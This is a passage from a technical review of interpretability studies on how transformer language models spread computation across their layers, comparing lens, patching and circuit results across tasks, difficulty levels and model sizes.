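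They used 20 random problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of complex maths problems, and 20 questions for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop factual questions. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops. But it counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out anything the second half of the model does for the current token. For example, the score would stay the same if a harder sum took more MLP layers at "=".

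Another experiment replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an average over many examples, to find up to which layer the model still needs that token. For a multi-step sum in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered equally until the middle of the network, including those for the later steps. This is good evidence that the model does not wait to finish the earlier steps before moving the later operands. The All-for-One experiments found the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B, which moved all three operands in layers 15 and 16. But these results show only when the operands leave their tokens, so the last position could still need more layers to combine five numbers than two.

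Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to twelve Qwen-2.5 models. These covered four sizes, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 to write long reasoning. The three datasets were HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest). They defined effective depth in several ways, including the layer where the additions switch from opposing the stream to strengthening it, and the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final output has fallen to half its maximum. The table gives both as relative depths for the instruction-tuned models.

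| Model | Layers | Switch: HellaSwag | Switch: GSM8K | Switch: AIME24 | Lens: HellaSwag | Lens: GSM8K | Lens: AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the effective share of depth is stable across model sizes and tasks. They attribute the distilled models' better reasoning to longer written text, not deeper computation for each token, because these models did not use a larger share of their depth than the base models.

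The numbers vary by up to 0.14 between tasks, but not in order of difficulty. In all four models the switch comes later on GSM8K than on the harder AIME24. The lens depth rises with difficulty in the 1.5B and 14B models, stays flat in the 7B model and falls slightly in the 32B model. Since HellaSwag contains no maths, differences between the datasets could reflect the kind of text as much as its difficulty. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are also unstable. For the distilled 1.5B model, the lens depth is 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.07 on GSM8K.

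Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps from each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each of the 48 layers of the 14B model. Maps between layers at the same relative depth predicted best, so the larger model seems to spread similar computation over more layers. But the maps predict the whole residual stream, so a circuit that uses a small part of it could move to a different relative depth without changing the error much. The name-completion circuit moved by up to about 0.2 in relative depth between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

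### What averaging over tokens can hide

Curth and colleagues suggest that these studies missed an effect because they averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Suppose only two of an answer's 50 tokens depend on the hard step. If those two move from a relative depth of 0.6 to 0.8 and the other 48 stay at 0.6, the average rises only to 0.608, a shift of less than one layer in an 80-layer model.

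These experiments are harder to interpret when the model writes out each intermediate result, because a harder problem can then lead to more tokens without any single token needing more computation. Csordás and colleagues describe chain-of-thought reasoning as moving the composition of results out of the network and into the text.

The explanation fits the study by Hu and colleagues better than it fits the depth score. Csordás and colleagues computed that score from the largest effect over tokens, so that a layer used only rarely would still count. But one demanding token can set the maximum, so an easy problem with one such token may score as high as a hard problem with many.

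### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues avoided both problems by using stories whose answer is a single token. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The story ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the right answer is "daughter". They generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops and tested 29 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

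The lens showed a difference only in the larger models. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on short chains started to rise several layers before accuracy on long ones. In most smaller models it rose at the same layer for every length, but these models did badly on the task, so they give little evidence about how a successful computation uses depth. Accuracy at the output can also understate how often a model computes the right answer. Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% of the ten-hop answers right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a fill-in-the-blank line instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the model was trained on particular formats.

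In patching experiments with about 30 stories per setting, Curth and colleagues changed one relation word, then restored the original activation at either that word or the last position. In longer stories, restoring it at the word stopped working at an earlier layer, and restoring it at the last position started working at an earlier layer on average. The model therefore seems to begin combining information at earlier layers when there is more of it.

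The finding that information reaches the last position earlier in longer stories is less certain than the finding that it leaves the changed word earlier. The original stories contained only brothers and sisters, and adding another sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the answer, so longer stories had more text but hardly any more relations to work out. When Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it did not reach the last position earlier.

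### Training on the task frees up layers

The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They compared LoRA, which adds small updates to selected weights (here only in attention), with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. Models trained either way solved new stories of up to ten hops.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
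| Mixing between tokens on longer chains | Starts earlier, ends later | Starts earlier, ends later |
| Answer readable later on longer chains | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Early layers with no mixing of meaning between tokens | Kept | Lost |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |
| Chains of 11 to 15 hops | Solved without loss | Performance drops |

The fully fine-tuned models used all their layers to combine relations, including the early ones that the four-stage scheme assigns to detokenization, probably because they no longer had to predict ordinary text. This suggests that the first stage boundary depends on what else the network has to do and isn't built into the architecture. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models fail on longer chains because they already use their full depth on the lengths they were trained on.

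Csordás and colleagues saw something similar in models with 244 million parameters that they trained from scratch on maths problems. These models used later layers for later steps of a calculation, whereas a fine-tuned Llama showed no such change on most examples. The effect was stronger in models that did not have to predict the question, and strongest in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same layers. They inspected only four examples, but the results agree with those on the family stories. A flat depth score in a general model may therefore reflect its training more than the limits of transformers.

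### Easy parts of a prediction

Difficulty also varies within a single answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, and proposed that models guess first and refine later. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction is one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer, but only about a third of the time at the last. About 80% of these early guesses change by the last layer.

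On multiple-choice questions and sentiment labels, the valid options rose to the top of the token ranking in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues tested this division in Pythia-6.9B by patching the residual stream at the last position of a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one.

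The patch shows that the type of answer becomes fixed at the last position around the middle of the network. It doesn't show that the model has finished collecting options by then because collecting them is easier. A late patch carries over everything the last position has received, and operands and translated concepts also arrive there at around half depth. The transition may therefore be another step that routes information to the last position.

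The next table shows the approximate layer at which the tuned lens's top-ranked token first matches the model's final prediction, with relative depth in brackets. Both models have 32 layers.

| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 (0.19) | 5 (0.19) |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 (0.66) | 20 (0.66) |
| One-token fact | 15 (0.50) | 20 (0.66) |
| First token of a longer fact | 25 (0.81) | 25 (0.81) |

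In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia's top prediction at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. The later tokens are easier partly because the prompt then includes the earlier ones. Once "New York" is in the text, the model hardly needs the original question to predict "City". Determiners are easier for a different reason. A model that guesses frequent words by default will sometimes be right at layer 5 without having computed anything about the sentence.

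These comparisons show that different predictions settle at different depths, but not that a single computation moves to a different depth when it gets harder. They also strengthen the case against averaging over tokens, because a text with more words like "the" would have a lower average depth even if its hard tokens needed just as many layers.

### A statistic that needs one more layer

A cleaner test changes only what the model has to compute. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained six-layer transformers on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each sequence is a series of rolls of a biased die, and the model can predict the next roll by counting how often each face has come up. In another, each symbol depends on the one before (a Markov chain), so the model must count which symbol follows which.

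A task vector is a direction in the residual stream that identifies which die or chain produced the sequence. When Yan and colleagues suppressed the task vectors of familiar dice or chains, predictions for those tasks got much worse, while predictions for new ones remained mostly intact. Suppressing a different set of directions had the opposite effect. This separation was clear in layers 1 to 4 for dice and layers 2 to 4 for Markov chains, counted from 0, so it started one layer deeper for the harder statistic.

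The computation also suggests that counting pairs takes one more layer than counting single symbols. A single attention layer can pool the symbols of a sequence into counts. To count pairs, each position must first find out which symbol came before it, just as the induction heads in the name-completion circuit depend on previous-token heads. Probing results are consistent with this. Yan and colleagues tried to predict the directions used for new tasks from simple statistics of the sequence. For dice, these statistics explained at least 83% of the variance at every layer. For Markov chains, they explained 1–4% up to layer 2, 61% at layer 3 and at least 79% after that. Suppressing the directions in early layers also hurt the Markov model, so it was already using some information there that the probes couldn't detect.

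The comparison is limited because it uses separately trained networks and because Yan and colleagues selected the bands themselves. Pretrained models show a similar but less clear contrast. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the persona behind a list of statements, which a model can identify by pooling the statements, was most distinct at layer 6 of 32, a relative depth of 0.19. Tasks such as translating words from 20 examples require pairing each input with its answer, and for these the task representation in the base model peaked at a relative depth of 0.41. The two measurements used different criteria for the best layer.

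### Moved boundaries and longer stages

The results look less contradictory once the start and the end of the work are separate.

| Harder version | Start of the work | End of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Harder maths or more hops, large pretrained models | No change found | No consistent change found |
| Longer family stories, pretrained models | Earlier | Later, in some larger models |
| Longer family stories, fine-tuned models | Earlier | Later |
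| Counting pairs instead of single symbols, six-layer models | One layer later | No change |

In the family stories, a longer chain mostly extends the same stage, because it adds more work of the same kind, which the models spread over more layers, both earlier and later. The Markov task instead adds a prerequisite, which delays the start of the work that depends on it. The four-stage scheme can accommodate longer stages because it allows them to overlap, but the delay is what we would expect if a task's computation determines the depth of each step.

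The size of that delay in a large model is unknown. One layer is 0.17 of the depth of a six-layer network, 0.03 of a 32-layer one and 0.01 of Llama 3.1 70B. If an extra prerequisite takes a fixed number of layers, as joining word pieces does in the Pythia models, Hu and colleagues could not have detected it in their measurements. The flat results are good evidence against large shifts with difficulty, such as a step moving from 0.5 to 0.8 of the depth, but weak evidence against shifts of a few layers.

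A hard problem might also need more computation than a single pass provides. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for sequences of skipped and repeated layers that would make four pretrained models answer maths problems correctly. In most of the models, the share of solvable problems that needed skipping or repeating rose with difficulty across five levels. Allowing the search to repeat layers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 42.3% to 70.3% on the easiest level and from 8.6% to 22.5% on the hardest.

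As with back-patching, these figures are upper limits. A shortage of layers can't fully explain the errors, since 34% of the problems that the standard pass got wrong could be solved with fewer layers. The search shows that extra or rearranged computation can help on hard problems, but not where each step happens in the standard pass.

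## Studies that put many tasks through one method

The single-task studies usually differ in task, model and method. Attribute extraction peaked later in GPT-2 XL than operand routing did in Llama-3-8B, but the first result comes from causal tracing with noise and the second from averaging and blocking. The choice of method can move a peak, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the task. Studies that run one method on many tasks in the same model largely remove this problem, so they give the most direct evidence on whether tasks share a sequence of stages. But a method that can't detect some kind of component will miss it in every task, and its absence will look like a universal pattern.

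### Moving a question into another story

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) uses 15 retrieval tasks in six areas: questions about a story, translation, factual recall, tracking quantities, completing a repeated pattern, and reading code. Each prompt consists of a context (such as the story) and a request (such as the question), and any request in a task can be paired with any of its contexts. The study tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and kept the 106 model-task pairs with accuracy above 70%.

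Their main experiment, request-patching, is a form of activation patching between two prompts that differ in both parts:

1. Run the model on a story about Christopher in Valencia, followed by a question about the city. Save the residual stream at the last token position after some layer.
2. Run it on a story about Michael in Cusco, followed by a question about the character's name. At the same layer and position, insert the saved stream.
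3. Let the remaining layers run and check the answer.

The table shows what each answer would mean, and the layers at which Pythia 2.8B, which has 32, gave it on this task.

| Answer | What the patch carried over | Layers patched |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | Nothing that affects the answer | Up to 13 |
| Cusco | The request, but not yet its answer | 15 and 16 |
| Valencia | The answer itself | From 27 |

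When the model answers "Cusco", it is applying the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story. The last position therefore encodes what to look for, but the model has not yet retrieved it. The answer changed abruptly from "Michael" to "Cusco" between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that earlier layers work out the request at the question's own tokens and that attention then carries it to the last position. This would be another routing step at about half depth, like the arrival of operands in Llama models.

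The score for the mixed answer was its probability divided by the model's usual probability for a right answer. At the best layer, the score was at least 70% in 98 of the 106 combinations. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results raises the score a little, but a model is very unlikely to produce the right mixed answer so often by accident. The method also worked when some prompts put the question before the story and others put it after, so the stream seems to hold the question's meaning and not its wording.

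A model has to work out the request before it can retrieve the answer, so the order of these two steps is mostly forced, and their depth is more informative. For story questions, every model that could do the task had a band of layers, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 of its depth, where the mixed answer dominated. Within a model, the layer with the strongest effect (the switch layer) was similar for most tasks. It came earlier for completing a repeated pattern, where "etmNX:" appears a second time and the model must copy what followed it the first time. The request in that task is only a string of characters, so the model has less to work out before it can search.

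There are two exceptions. In large models, request-patching mostly failed on the pattern task. Variengien and Winsor suggest that these models have enough heads per layer to process the request and search for the answer in overlapping layers, so no single layer separates the two steps. In Llama 2 70B, the switch layer fell between layers 39 and 43 of 80 for every task, including the pattern task. Variengien and Winsor could not say whether this comes from the model's size or its architecture. The results therefore support the view that the depth of the switch depends on the task in most of the models but is fixed in the largest one.

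The regularity also disappears at the level of single components, since different heads carry out what looks like the same retrieval step on different prompts. For each story question, Variengien and Winsor listed the heads and MLPs in Pythia 2.8B that supplied more than 3% of the direct effect on the answer. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of these components. When the researchers repeated the measurement on the same prompt with different corrupted prompts, the overlap was 83%, so noise in the method explains little of the difference. Even among prompts that asked for the city, the overlap was only 23%. Head 9 of layer 22 retrieves the city only if it is Cusco, and head 3 of layer 20 only if it is Valencia.

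### The name-completion circuit on a second task

Merullo and colleagues found the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 medium and examined whether the model also uses it for another task, Colored Objects. In this task, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. About 78% of the heads in one circuit are also in the other. Both circuits include heads that detect a repeated word and mover heads that copy the answer from the prompt.

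The circuits differ mainly in the middle. The S-inhibition heads do little on the colour questions, where other heads bring information about the queried object to the last position. When Merullo and colleagues made three inhibition heads and the negative head act against the wrong colours, the model's accuracy on these questions rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

The two tasks use the same order of steps at similar depths, which is evidence for a shared sequence. But both tasks consist of copying a word from the prompt, so they probably share heads because they need similar computations. It would be more surprising if the same heads were also used for addition or translation.

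### Twelve tasks in GPT-2 small

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, including name completion, Colored Objects, greater-than comparisons, capital cities, subject-verb agreement and pronouns. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs no corrupted prompts. They wrote 100 examples of each task, each with five paraphrases, and computed the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, averaging over paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. Within each layer, they found the few directions that account for 95% of the variation between examples and scored each attention head and MLP matrix by how much it contributes to them.

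To compare two tasks $s$ and $t$, they measured how far the directions of the same unit $u$ coincide:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(u,s,t)=\frac{\lVert (U_u^s)^\top U_u^t\rVert_F^2}{\min(\rho_u^s,\rho_u^t)}$$

The columns of $U_u^s$ are the unit's main directions for task $s$, and $\rho_u^s$ is the number of these directions. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. Zhang and colleagues weighted this overlap by the unit's importance in both tasks and then labelled units as universal, shared within a family of tasks, or specific to one task.

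| Layers | Relative depth | Attention heads found |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.08–0.25 | Nine universal heads, almost nothing else |
| 3–6 | 0.33–0.58 | No family or task-specific heads |
| 7–11 | 0.67–1.00 | Heads for families and single tasks |

The labels alone are weak evidence that the tasks share units. A unit counts as universal if its score is in the top tenth of all units, so some units would get the label even if the tasks had very little in common. The method may also favour early layers, since Zhang and colleagues found that gradients on name completion have a common direction dominated by those layers.

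The causal test is stronger evidence. It measured how much the logit difference rose when the residual stream was restricted to the directions of one set of units, compared with random sets of the same size. The table gives the rise for some of the sets.

| Set of units | Size | Greater-than (2 tasks) | Agreement (3 tasks) | Pronouns (2 tasks) | Name completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 9 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 1.74 to 1.79 | 1.82 to 4.51 | 0.86 |
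| Greater-than | 2 | 0.32 to 0.40 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.06 to −0.02 | −0.50 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.95 to 2.20 | −0.01 |
| Name completion | 6 | −0.21 to −0.12 | −0.08 to −0.04 | −0.46 to −0.16 | 0.67 |

The universal heads helped on all twelve tasks, so the model seems to use the same early heads across tasks. The late heads are less task-specific than their labels suggest. Zhang and colleagues write that the greater-than heads have no significant effect on the other ten tasks, but their results show a significant fall on name completion. The agreement heads raised scores on the pronoun tasks more than on agreement itself, which the researchers take as a sign that the model reuses these heads to link a pronoun to a person. A head's family therefore depends on which tasks the researchers included.

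The empty middle is the least reliable part of the pattern. In GPT-2 small, the name-completion circuit has six heads in layers 3 to 6, including all four induction heads. Spectral Circuit Analysis finds the S-inhibition and name mover heads well but tends to miss induction and duplicate-token heads, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe the universal heads as the kind associated with induction, but the known induction heads in this model are in layers 5 and 6. If the method misses such heads on every task, it would produce an empty middle whether or not the model has one.

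The study also placed neither name completion nor Colored Objects in a family, because neither was similar enough to any other task. This is consistent with the 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium, because two tasks can use the same head along different directions. The families were almost the same in a second small model, Pythia-160M, where only one task (naming a person's profession) changed families.

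The four-stage scheme describes functions, not components, so it is compatible with shared early heads and specialised late ones. For example, the greater-than heads and the name movers could both be doing prediction ensembling, for different words. Testing the scheme requires knowing what each set of heads does, and the study determined this for hardly any heads beyond the known name-completion heads.

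### The same layers but different neurons

A much larger study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), ran 46 tasks through six models that can reason, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (maths, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

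One study used attribution patching to estimate the effect of every MLP neuron and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Pairs of tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and pairs from different domains shared 3.0%. The study then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative prompt and measured the drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

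| Domain of the replaced neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The domains are therefore largely but not completely separate. Two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

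The top neurons of all four domains sit mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, and only language neurons are also common in early layers. Han and colleagues see a hierarchy in which early layers parse the text and later ones reason about it. This fits the general direction of the four-stage scheme and suggests that the decisive computation for quite different tasks can happen at similar depths.

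The method could produce part of this similarity. It ranks neurons by their effect on the difference between two answers, and late neurons write directly to the logits in every task. In GPT-J, the first layer's MLP had a large effect at the operand tokens of a sum, yet few of the top neurons for formal reasoning are in early layers here. An early layer's effect may be spread over too many neurons for any one to reach the top 0.1%. Attribution patching is also a linear estimate, which is probably less accurate for early neurons because their output passes through more layers.

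Han and colleagues checked that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the split between domains. In GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, language separated from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning didn't separate from one another. Because this control concerns which neurons the tasks use, it doesn't show whether the similar depths come from the models or from the method.

### One task in several models

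*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) keeps the task fixed and changes the model. It tests induction, the completion of A B … A with B, in dense and mixture-of-experts models of up to 7 billion total parameters. Xu looked for heads that attend from the second A to the token after the first, removed them together, and compared the damage with the effect of removing random heads in the same layers. Three to six heads were necessary in every model. The absolute effects are small in the billion-parameter models, which scored only 1.0% to 4.8% on the random test sequences before any heads were removed.

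The function is the same across models, but the heads that perform it and their depths differ. In Pythia 1B, one induction head is in layer 4 of 16 (relative depth 0.31), about as early as those in GPT-2 medium and much earlier than those in GPT-2 small.

Xu trained the same 51-million-parameter architecture six times on children's stories that regularly included a secret code and a question asking for it. All six copies learned the task, but each used different heads. In one copy, removing four heads from the first of its eight layers lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect.

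This copy therefore retrieves a word from the context at a relative depth of 0.13, while Pythia 2.8B doesn't finish retrieving the answer to a story question until about 0.85. One likely reason is that the question about the code is always the same, so the small model doesn't have to work out the request and can start searching at once. Similarly, the pattern task has an early switch layer because its request is simple. The comparison is rough, since the models also differ greatly in size and training.

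On tasks with several steps, even the mechanism may differ between models. Xu reports in a companion paper that model families use different main attention patterns to solve the same task, such as name completion or greater-than. In the recall study by Choe and colleagues, model families also differed in how much they relied on early attention. A task therefore constrains which functions a model needs, but it doesn't fix which components perform them or, in some cases, how.

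### How unlike circuits average into stages

Circuits can differ this much even though whole-model measurements show regular stages. The table describes four invented tasks in a model divided into five equal bands of depth. "Compute" means working out something new, "move" means bringing information to the last position, and "promote" means raising the answer's logit.

| Task | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
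|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact | Compute | Compute | Move | Promote | Promote |
| Add two numbers | Wait | Wait | Move | Compute | Promote |
| Combine two facts | Compute | Move | Compute | Move | Promote |
| Copy a name | Wait | Move | Promote | Promote | Promote |
| **Share computing** | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| **Share moving** | 0% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Share promoting** | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

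Only one of the four tasks, recall, follows the three overlapping stages that the average shares seem to show, in which computing is most common at the start, moving in the middle and promoting at the end. Addition moves its inputs before it computes, the two-fact question alternates between operations, and copying involves no computing. No stage boundary in the averages matches a change that occurs in all four tasks.

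The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If nine out of ten prompts were sums, computing would peak between 0.6 and 0.8 instead of at the start. The stages of Lad and colleagues describe the mix in ordinary text, where sums are rare. A regular average could therefore come from one sequence shared by all tasks or from several different ones, and telling these apart requires measurements on single tasks or single prompts.

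Such measurements are harder on realistic problems than on templates. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced individual failures of small Qwen3 models on instruction-following, maths, coding and agent benchmarks. The agent prompts average more than 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They followed the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the layers to the input, which gives a relevance score for every token at every layer.

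Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a clean pair of tokens. Even among these, Tan and colleagues found the traces informative in some cases but not in general. So applying one method to many cases doesn't guarantee equally clear results for each.

Their relevance scores could still help test the stages. Researchers could sum each trace's changes in relevance separately over the early, middle and late layers, then compare the spread between traces with the average for each benchmark. If most traces had the same profile as the average, the stages would describe individual computations. If the profile appeared only after averaging, it would be a property of the sample, as in the invented table.
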